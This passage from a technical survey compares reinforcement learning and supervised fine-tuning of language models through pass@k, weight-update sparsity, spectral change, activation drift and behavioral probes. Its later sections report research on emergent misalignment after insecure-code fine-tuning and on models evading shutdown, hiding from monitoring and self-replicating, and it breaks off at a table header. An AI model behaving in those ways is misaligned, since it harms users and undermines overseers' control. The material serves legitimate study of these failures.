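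Removing the 33 problems makes both crossovers disappear. At *k* = 128 this must happen, because removing the losses leaves only ties and gains. Some locking must also be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all of its next 128 with probability 0.37. Of the 27 problems that the reference solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 44 percent and DeepScaleR never solved 59 percent. Both rates are above 37 percent, but not by a wide margin. More sampling gives stronger evidence. After 4,352 attempts at each of the 22 problems that ProRL had lost in the 16,000-token test, 13 still had no correct answer.

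The wrong answers are the best evidence that training had a specific effect. More than 99 percent of the tuned models' attempts at the locked problems ended normally with a final answer, so truncation does not explain the failures. In the 32,000-token test, between 51 and 58 percent of those attempts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32 percent on equally hard problems that had not locked. That answer was also the reference model's most common wrong answer in about half of the cases.

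In one geometry problem, the tuned model correctly worked out that certain corner regions overlap, then returned to a simpler calculation that ignores the overlap. It gave the resulting wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang also had ProRL continue from the opening of a correct solution generated by the reference model. On the persistently locked problems, ProRL never reached a correct answer from the first 128 tokens, and did so only 17 percent of the time from the first 4,096. A bad opening therefore doesn't fully explain the errors.

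Problems that the reference solves equally often can have very different solve rates after fine-tuning. The reference solved two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang attributes such differences to how the reference's errors are distributed, using a formula for a policy that training both sharpens and rewards.

Sharpening a model's distribution can lower its success rate when its errors are concentrated in one answer and raise it when they are spread over many. Suppose each answer is a single response, and the reference model is right 10 percent of the time on two problems. On the first it always makes the same mistake, and on the second its errors are split evenly among 90 answers. Squaring every probability and rescaling changes the success rate to 1.2 percent on the first problem and 53 percent on the second.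 If the reward then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten, the rates become 11 and 92 percent.

Liu derives losses differently, from competition between strategies that many problems share. Suppose 80 percent of the problems can be solved only with algebra and the rest only with geometry, and a model picks each method half of the time. If training raises its use of algebra to 90 percent, pass@1 rises from 0.50 to 0.74, but the chance of solving a geometry problem in one attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the original model has the higher pass@k from *k* = 3 onward. Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must make some problem less likely to be solved. A crossover also requires assuming that the loss affects the hardest problems. Neither condition has to hold, since one method that works on nearly all problems can replace several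 narrow ones without any loss.

### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public checkpoints differ in starting model, data and length of training, so Yang trained several models from one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The comparison therefore measures change from a pretrained prior. Four runs used GRPO for 100 updates with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers, and one of these runs had a KL penalty ten times weaker than the others. A fifth run used SFT on 1,405 problems with reference solutions.

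The test had 3,000 new problems. Every model answered each problem 256 times, then 4,096 more times if it was one of the 700 that were hard for at least one model.

| Training | Curves cross at *k* = | Lead at *k* = 4,096 | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 points | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
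| GRPO, groups of 4, weak KL penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| SFT | Never | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

All four GRPO models fell behind near *k* = 200 and had not recovered by 4,096. The deficits are small, from 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, and every GRPO band at the largest *k* includes zero. Only the run with groups of eight has a supported crossover, and that support comes from losses at smaller *k*. The similarity of the four curves makes a real loss more plausible, but the runs aren't independent because they share a starting model and test problems. They were also 17 to 30 times shorter than the training of DeepScaleR or ProRL, so they don't show what prolonged RL would do to this model.

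The SFT model led by 24 problems at *k* = 4,096, and the band for that lead stays above zero. Part of the lead could come from the 3,072-token limit. Under a similar limit on another set of problems, the same pretrained model was cut off before finishing 12.8 percent of its answers.

Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast at a larger scale when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with either SFT or DAPO. The number of problems solved within 256 attempts rose or stayed level on all six benchmarks after SFT, but fell on four of them after DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 36 percent for the SFT model. At *k* = 256, the DAPO model solved 55 percent, the pretrained model 63 percent, and the SFT model 67 percent.

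A KL penalty doesn't appear to protect coverage. Weakening it tenfold made little difference in Yang's runs. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. This fits the direction of the penalty, which increases very little when the model drops a rare response.

### Problems gained and lost behind one average

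A model's pass@k can stay the same while the set of problems it solves changes. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, on part of LiveBench, AceReason-Nemotron 7B and its reference model each solved 12 problems, but only 10 were the same. Average pass@k can also fall even when the model solves some problems that its reference did not.

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR. Some problems that the pretrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. They therefore argue that a model may have learned to solve new problems even if the total number it can solve falls.

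Their explanation starts from how quickly pass@k approaches 1. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably improve pass@256, and it may make correct solutions to other problems less likely. In their run, continuing from the fifth epoch to the twentieth raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

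If this is right, much of the lost coverage comes from training too long on problems the model can already solve. Yuan and colleagues tested this by updating only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the pretrained model's on difficult benchmarks. When they updated on problems with higher success rates, pass@256 fell, and the decline was larger for higher success rates. Standard GRPO gives no weight to a group in which every answer failed, so training on these problems requires another way to learn from failures.

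Another way to reach such problems is to supply some of the missing text. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the problems that a model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO. Averaged over five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain can't be credited to RL alone, because the stronger model's solutions introduced text that the model being trained might never have sampled. It does show that later training could extend the coverage of these starting models.

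### Agents with tools: pass@(k,T)

For a model that uses tools, more attempts may not make up for too few steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the film before it knows whose nationality to search for. If it can search only once, repeating the attempt helps only when it already knows one of the facts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each can use up to *T* rounds of interaction. With *T* = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

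One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO to answer questions using a search tool, and another with SFT on expert solutions to the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of the 100 test problems of each type each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times per attempt, but had no tool for mathematics.

| Test problems | Before training | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
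|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model did slightly worse than the comparison model with one attempt, at 33.5 percent against 36.3, but better from about four attempts onward. This is the reverse of a crossover in which the RL model starts ahead and then falls behind. Zhai and colleagues interpret the result as RL expanding what the agent can do.

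The evidence for that is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly, in either direction, about one time in five. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that the agent could not solve a problem before training. If it had a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 64 slightly more than half the time. The contrast with SFT is stronger, with nine problems that only the RL model solved and one that only the SFT model solved.

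Both the RL model and the original stopped benefiting after two rounds of searches, so longer chains of searches don't explain the difference. The RL model also kept its variety, averaging 45.5 different search sequences per problem in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 before training and 14.7 after SFT. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a reweighting of strategies that the original model already had. This resembles the mechanism in the sharpening account, but here it raised coverage. Their SFT result also differs from those in mathematics, where imitation widened coverage, so neither RL nor SFT has a fixed effect on coverage.

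### What pass@k says about distance

Pass@k compares two models only by the outcomes a checker scores. If training replaces every algebraic proof with a geometric one and the final answers stay correct, pass@k doesn't change, although the KL divergence could be enormous. At large *k*, pass@k also changes little when a model improves on problems it could already solve. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1 to 90 percent requires at least 3.8 nats of KL divergence on that problem but raises pass@256 only from 0.92 to 1.

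Pass@k is most informative about rare outcomes, but the sample size limits how rare an outcome it can detect. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every finite response some positive probability, so in theory it can solve any problem that has a correct answer, given enough attempts. A claim that a model can't solve a problem therefore always refers to a certain number of attempts. Extrapolating to a larger number is risky. Success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both usually produce no correct answer in 256 attempts, yet they imply a pass@4,096 of 0.98 and 0.04. Yang tried to predict the results of the controlled runs at 4,096 attempts from 256 answers per problem, and the best estimate had the wrong sign for two of the five models.

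If a model fails all *n* attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 8,192 failed attempts, that limit is roughly one in 2,700, low enough that RL would seldom sample a correct answer to reinforce.

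## Distance between weights

KL divergence, entropy and pass@k all depend on the prompts and samples that a researcher chooses. Comparing weights avoids this dependence because the researcher subtracts one checkpoint from the other without running either model. This requires access to both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same architecture.

### The size of the update

Let $\theta_0$ be the list of all weights in the reference and $\theta_1$ the same list for the tuned model. The simplest distance is the norm of the difference. Dividing it by the norm of the original weights gives the relative change:

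$$\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{1,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2},\qquad \frac{\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|_2}{\|\theta_0\|_2}$$

The absolute norm grows with the number of weights. If every weight moves by 0.0001, the norm is 3.9 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 11.8 for one with 14 billion. The relative change corrects for this. It is 0.5 percent in both models if their weights have a typical size of 0.02.

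RL can change behavior with an even smaller update. Verma trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps on mathematics, and the relative change in the main parts of the network was about 0.1 percent. (Verma's table gives the overall figure as 0.001 percent, but its entries for the separate parts are around 0.001, so the percent sign is probably a mistake.)

Neither norm shows where the weights changed or in which direction. Moving a thousand weights by 0.001 each produces about the same norm as moving a single weight by 0.032.

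### Update sparsity and bfloat16

Update sparsity is the share of weights that fine-tuning left unchanged. It does not measure the size or direction of the changes, and it depends heavily on the number format in which the weights are stored.

Most developers run their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighboring values differ by 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Near 0.02, neighboring values are 0.000122 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them must move by about 0.000061 before it rounds to the next. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), the learning rate was 0.000003. At that rate, the weight near 0.02 would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed, and a weight of 0.2 would need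 about 160. Standard training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small movements accumulate.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that at each step about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, found that three RL algorithms each changed about 1 percent of the stored weights in Qwen3-8B per step. These per-step figures can't be compared with the sparsity of a whole run. If a new random 1 percent of weights changed at every step, about 63 percent would have changed at least once after 100 steps.

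When both checkpoints are stored in bfloat16, a weight can appear unchanged even if it moved in the 32-bit copy kept during training. This happens when its total movement was too small to round to the next bfloat16 value, a threshold of about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the weight's size.

A fixed tolerance makes the count less accurate. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a weight could then double from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a change of more than a hundred representable values, and still count as unchanged. The problem affects weights below about 0.002, where neighboring values are less than 0.00001 apart. For checkpoints saved in bfloat16, this tolerance can only overstate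 sparsity, because weights with identical stored values always count as unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues use a relative tolerance of 0.1 percent instead. This is smaller than the gap between any two neighboring values, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same.

### Does RL train only a small subnetwork?

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints of ten models from before and after RL. The checkpoints covered seven algorithms, including preference methods such as DPO, which they count as RL. RL left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent for SFT. They concluded that RL updates a small subnetwork of 5 to 30 percent of the weights. The changed weights were spread evenly across layers.

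Zhu and colleagues repeated the count on newer checkpoints with their relative tolerance. The table shows some of the results.

| Starting checkpoint | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO, mathematics | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 18.8% |
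| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL, mathematics | 91.7% |

Across all models, RLVR left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 percent unchanged. The two Qwen3-14B runs are the fairest comparison because they started from the same pretrained model and reached similar performance in mathematics. The ProRL figure excludes the earlier distillation, which is a form of SFT.

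RL may adjust most of the network, with many of the changes too small to alter the stored weights. The sparsity of the stored changes largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, as one would expect if this were so. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which most of the sparsity disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky measured dense gradients, which makes it doubtful that RL generally gives most weights no training signal, although Mukherjee and colleagues had described about 70 percent of the weights in one run as untouched throughout training.

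Verma used a stricter cutoff, counting a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the original weights, and found that none had. The apparent size of the subnetwork can thus range from nothing to almost the whole model, depending on the cutoff.

Differences in learning rate also complicate the comparison of RL with SFT. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL typically uses lower rates, and the developers of public checkpoints chose their own settings. Mukherjee and colleagues attach more importance to whether the training text resembles what the model already writes. SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on less familiar text left only about 7 percent unchanged in two other models. A KL penalty made almost no difference: the share of unchanged weights was 69.8 percent with it and 68.8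 percent without it. These results suggest that the source of the text matters more than whether the method is SFT or RL, although learning rates may have varied here too.

Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models while freezing every weight outside the subnetwork. The retrained models did at least as well as the originals, and one scored 72.2 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8 percent for its original. Every weight in the retrained models was within 0.0001 of its counterpart in the originals. But this tolerance is loose, because at a learning rate of one millionth, a weight needs about 100 steps in one direction to move that far.

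Freezing other sets of weights shows how much it matters which ones are trained. Zhu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 500 steps and averaged its accuracy on four mathematics tests. Training all the weights gave 58.6 percent, training a selected 74 percent of the weights in the linear layers gave 58.4, and training a random set of the same size gave 56.9. The random set came within two points of full training, so training can succeed with many different sets of weights.

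### The same positions in different runs

Different RL runs from one checkpoint tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that all began as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but used different data and algorithms. They measured the overlap between two runs with the Jaccard index, the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one changed. In the network's thirteenth block, the average overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

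For one type of matrix, the index was 0.58, compared with a chance level of 0.43, which corresponds to two runs that each change 60 percent of the weights. At an index of 0.58, each run changed about 73 percent of the weights that the other changed, instead of the expected 60 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar excess with two runs that differed only in random seed, where 61 percent of the changed weights were shared, compared with 37 percent by chance.

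Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers RL toward certain regions. The changed weights form stripes along the rows and columns of the matrices, which would not happen if they were scattered randomly. The researchers also rotated the weights of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training, without altering what the model computed. In those layers, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to the chance level, while it stayed high in the other layers.

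Rounding alone could account for much of the overlap, because the stored values of small weights change more easily. Suppose half of the weights are small and have a 90 percent chance of changing, while the other half are large and have a 30 percent chance. Two otherwise unrelated runs would each change 60 percent of the weights, and their expected overlap would be 0.60, compared with the baseline of 0.43, which assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than expected by chance. The rotation experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a rotation also changes which weights are small.

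Two runs can change the same weights in opposite directions. If one run adds 0.001 to a set of weights and another subtracts 0.001 from the same set, the overlap is perfect but the updates are opposite. Two runs that reward opposite behaviors could therefore have a high overlap. The cosine between the updates would show the difference, since it is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

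### Singular values and singular directions

Spectral measures describe how an update changes the structure of a weight matrix. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of separate routes from input to output:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

Each route multiplies the input's component along the direction $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The leading directions are those with the largest singular values.

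One measure is the relative change in the singular values. Another is the rotation of the leading directions, which takes the *k* leading output directions before and after training as the columns of $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{1,k}$ and finds the angles between the spaces they span:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\|\sigma(W_1)-\sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2},\qquad \cos\alpha_i=\sigma_i\big(U_{0,k}^{\top}U_{1,k}\big)$$

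The same calculation works for the input directions. Both measures require decomposing every matrix being compared. Drift leaves out the directions, and rotation leaves out the singular values and any directions beyond the leading *k*.

Some matrices with two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere show how far the measures can disagree:

| Diagonal before | Diagonal after | Relative change | Singular-value drift | Rotation of leading direction |
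|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2.2, 1.1 | 10% | 10% | 0° |
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 63% | 0 | 90° |
| 1.01, 1 | 1, 1.01 | 1% | 0 | 90° |

In the last row, a tiny update rotates the leading direction by 90 degrees because the two singular values were almost equal. Wedin's theorem bounds the sine of the largest angle by the size of the update divided by the gap between singular values *k* and *k* + 1, so even a small update can cause a large rotation when the gap is small.

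Updates of the same size can also rotate the leading directions of real models' matrices by different amounts. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) applied equally large updates to eight matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A dense update rotated the leading directions by 10 degrees, while randomly rescaling blocks of the matrix rotated them by 33 degrees. These figures are the largest angle among 16 directions, but *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the mean angle, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

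Zhu and colleagues found small rotations and almost no drift after RLVR, and much more of both after SFT. The pattern held for the pair of Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematics scores, and RL-trained agents also showed little change. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly summarizes the literature as showing that SFT changes the leading directions while RL mostly leaves them unchanged.

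Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found a less clear division. They studied 12 sequences of training stages in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine between the singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 at every stage, including SFT. However, uniform scaling doesn't change this cosine. Multiplying every singular value by 1.1 leaves it at 1 but gives a drift of 10 percent. Qi and colleagues report that the larger changes in their models were close to uniform scaling, so their result may be compatible with the drift that Zhu and colleagues saw after SFT.

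They also tested whether the changes in strength matter for performance. From each tuned model they removed the part of the update that rescaled the pretrained routes and kept the parts that connected inputs to different outputs or used directions outside those routes. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved the average on five mathematics tests by at least a point, the reduced model scored within 4.3 points of the full one. (A loss of that size could still wipe out a small gain.)

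The exception was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which lost 20.3 points. Without the rescaling, it often kept changing its approach without reaching an answer, and it wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per response, up from 46.

### Large weight changes without a change in behavior, and the reverse

Very different weights can compute the same function. Multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying it by −2 and then by −3. Zhu and colleagues used a rotation on Qwen3-4B-Base that works similarly. In an attention layer, one matrix produces vectors that another matrix multiplies. Applying the same rotation *R* to both matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged, because $RR^{\top}=I$. A random rotation typically changes a matrix by about 140 percent of its norm, while Verma's RL run changed the weights by about 0.1 percent.

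Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, and permuting the heads consistently across the matrices also preserves the output. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce large rotations or permutations by itself, but small changes that preserve the output still add to the weight distance.

The opposite can happen too, because models are much more sensitive to some changes than to others. For a small update Δ, the divergence between the two policies is approximately

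$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the response probabilities depend on each direction in weight space. If *F* is 20 along one direction and 0.002 along another, a step of length 0.1 costs 0.1 nats in the first direction and 0.00001 nats in the second.

Zhu and colleagues use this relation to bound how far one RL update can move the weights. If the update changes the policy by a KL of at most *K* nats, and *F* is at least μ along every direction the update uses, the norm of the update is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. A small KL therefore guarantees a small weight change only in directions where the model is sensitive. With *K* = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for μ = 2 but 10 for μ = 0.0002. Along a rotation that preserves the function, *F* is zero and the bound no longer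 applies.

In Verma's run, the weights changed by 0.1 percent, and accuracy on the AIME with extended reasoning fell from 45.8 to 22.2 percent, although the training had been on mathematics. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with RL through a LoRA adapter scored 46.7 percent, about the same as the original. Verma suspects that full fine-tuning damaged the input and output layers, which LoRA does not modify, but no experiment isolated this cause.

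### Drift in internal activations

Comparing activations, the vectors that a network computes while processing text, falls between comparing weights and comparing outputs. Researchers give both models the same text and compare the size and direction of the vectors at each layer. If they use the vectors that each layer outputs, the measure excludes changes that cancel within a layer. In the attention example above, the vectors inside the layer rotate, but the layer's output stays the same. Like KL, activation drift depends on the chosen text.

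Verma compared the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, on a fixed batch of neutral prompts. Across a small number of runs, models whose vectors had grown in norm tended to perform better than those whose vectors had shrunk. Verma describes this as evidence that direction matters more than distance. But growth or shrinkage in norm is a change in length, so the result doesn't show that the vectors changed direction.

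Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated how much each connection between components affects the model's predictions. They multiplied the activation passing through each connection by the gradient of the loss, which approximates the effect of removing that connection. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved. The connections generally became stronger and more varied in strength after GRPO or PPO, but the changes after DPO were weak or inconsistent.

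The reference in each pair was an SFT or distilled checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues measured each model on its own answers, so some of the difference between the two may come from the text. Running both models on both sets of answers would separate the effect of the text from that of the model.

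## Behavioral probes

A behavioral probe compares two models' responses to the same fixed set of prompts or tasks. It tests directly how behavior has changed, whereas weights and activations show only where the network has changed. For problems with a correct answer, researchers can compare the models' pass@k scores. Other probes test whether a model deceives users, helps with dangerous requests or argues against being shut down.

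### How to build a probe

Researchers have to give both models the same prompts in the same format and sample from them with the same settings. Otherwise, a difference in the results may come from the test instead of the models. Researchers then use a scoring rule to turn each response into a number and calculate an effect size, usually the difference between the two models' rates of some behavior, with an uncertainty interval.

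Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a behavioral probe with 3,202 items on eight types of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answers each free-form prompt ten times. Two language models score every answer from 0 to 100 for conduct and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its conduct score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, so rambling isn't mistaken for bad conduct.

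A behavioral probe needs a rule for counting refusals. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals to help with a weapon in the total, because refusing is good conduct there, but drop refusals to answer factual questions, because they leave nothing to check. If a model refuses 60 of 100 prompts and misbehaves on 10 of the others, its misbehavior rate is 10 percent when refusals are included in the total and 25 percent when they are excluded.

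For nearly every training dataset, a second copy of the model was fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. This control separates the effect of the bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning on that subject at all. Each fine-tuned model is compared with the instruction-tuned model it started from, not the pretrained one.

As with pass@k, extra responses to the same prompts add less precision than new prompts would. Suppose a model gives 50 responses to each of eight prompts and misbehaves every time on one prompt and never on the others, for an overall rate of 12.5 percent. Treating the 400 responses as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points, but accounting for the choice of prompts raises it to about 12 points. Results also vary with the random seed of the fine-tuning run, and measuring that variation requires repeated training runs.

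### Format or disposition?

A pretrained model continues text and may not treat a prompt as a request. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) lists typical failures, in which the model repeats the question, invents further questions or adds background instead of answering. A judge may score such text as bad behavior and so count a difference in format as a difference in disposition.

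*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often a model's advice misses the user's goal. For OLMo-2 7B, the rate was 35.2 percent in the pretrained model, 24.8 percent after SFT and 9.6 percent after DPO. On one group of empathy prompts, SFT reduced the rate from 91.4 to 31.4 percent. According to the paper, this drop came from the model learning to follow instructions. On prompts that combined a practical constraint with a user's distress, the rate was 52.3 percent both before and after SFT, then fell to 13.8 percent after DPO. The drop after DPO is better evidence of a changed disposition, because the SFT model could already answer in the expected form.

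One remedy is to use a task that suits both pretrained and fine-tuned models, such as completing sentences, which models learn in pretraining and can still do after fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) asks models to complete 240 neutral openings, like "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

Researchers can also score fixed responses without generating any text. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to paired aligned ones. This works for any model that assigns probabilities to text, but even a large shift may have little effect on what the model generates. An answer that becomes a thousand times more likely, going from one in a billion to one in a million, will still almost never appear.

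A third approach is to teach the answer format first, as in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), where every model initially goes through SFT so that it answers with the number of an option. The drawback is that the comparison can no longer start from the pretrained model.

### Misconduct far from the training task

Probes are most useful for finding changes that nobody trained for. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls to eradicate humanity, while a copy trained on secure code did not. Measuring KL divergence only on programming prompts could not have revealed this effect, which they named emergent misalignment.

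The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study's eight main questions were chosen after the fact because they produced interesting behavior. The misalignment rate was about 20 percent on those questions, but 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models with two random seeds each. The table shows, on a ten-point scale, how much more misaligned the insecure-code copy was than the secure-code copy.

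| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (not significant) | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (not significant) | +2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (not significant) | +1.00 |
| Seven others | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Only two open models showed the effect with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein take as a sign that training on insecure code erodes alignment from earlier training. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which had not gone through the chat model's alignment training, also got worse with one of the seeds.

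In these runs the models learned to write insecure code before the misalignment appeared. Stopping early kept 93 percent of the task performance on average. But Schreiber and Goldstein define the safe stopping point as the last checkpoint that did not differ statistically significantly from the control, so an effect too small to detect may already have been present.

Edward Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that rank-1 LoRA adapters are enough to produce emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the result in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter adds a matrix of the form $uv^{\top}$ to a weight matrix. For a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix, it has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. The update can still be large and change every weight in the matrix, so neither its norm nor its sparsity would reveal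 how simple it is. Its simplicity is also a poor guide to how widely behavior will change.

A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in the direction models have moved. Across eight models and 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues found fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate but very different profiles over the eight behaviors. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while fine-tuning on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

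How a model's alignment varies across prompts after narrow fine-tuning may depend partly on the pretrained prior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations recorded on the test prompts before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores afterward. This worked with activations from either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model. But activations also encode a prompt's subject, and some subjects may simply give a model more opportunity to cause harm.

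### Can a prompt replace fine-tuning?

If a prompt alone makes the pretrained model act like the tuned one, the pretrained model could already produce the tuned behavior. Lin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by placing a system prompt and three fixed examples of polite, well-organized answers before each request. On a set of 1,000 instructions, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B prompted this way matched or surpassed their tuned counterparts, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

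Lin and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Of the tokens the chat version chose, 77.7 percent were also the pretrained model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. The tokens that shifted were mostly greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers. Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of tuning mainly teaches style. However, counting ranks can understate the change, because a top-ranked token whose probability rises from 51 to 99 percent keeps its rank. Cross-sampling has also shown that a few percent of the tokens can determine whether an answer is correct.

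A prompt can make the pretrained model behave like the tuned one even when the two models are far apart. Suppose the pretrained model responds like an assistant 1 percent of the time without the prompt and 99 percent of the time with it, while the tuned model does so 99 percent of the time without any prompt. If we consider only whether a response is assistant-like, the tuned model is 4.5 nats from the unprompted pretrained model and zero from the prompted one. A failed prompt is even weaker evidence about the distance between the models, since a better prompt might have worked.

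More recent evidence concerns conduct that is harder to copy from a few examples. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen3 on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hiding from monitoring, self-replication and similar behavior. Researchers call these behaviors instrumental because they could help an AI system with almost any goal. One short suffix encouraged them and another prohibited them. The table gives the percentage of usable answers that a judge model labeled instrumental.

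| Model | Encouraging suffix | Prohibiting suffix |
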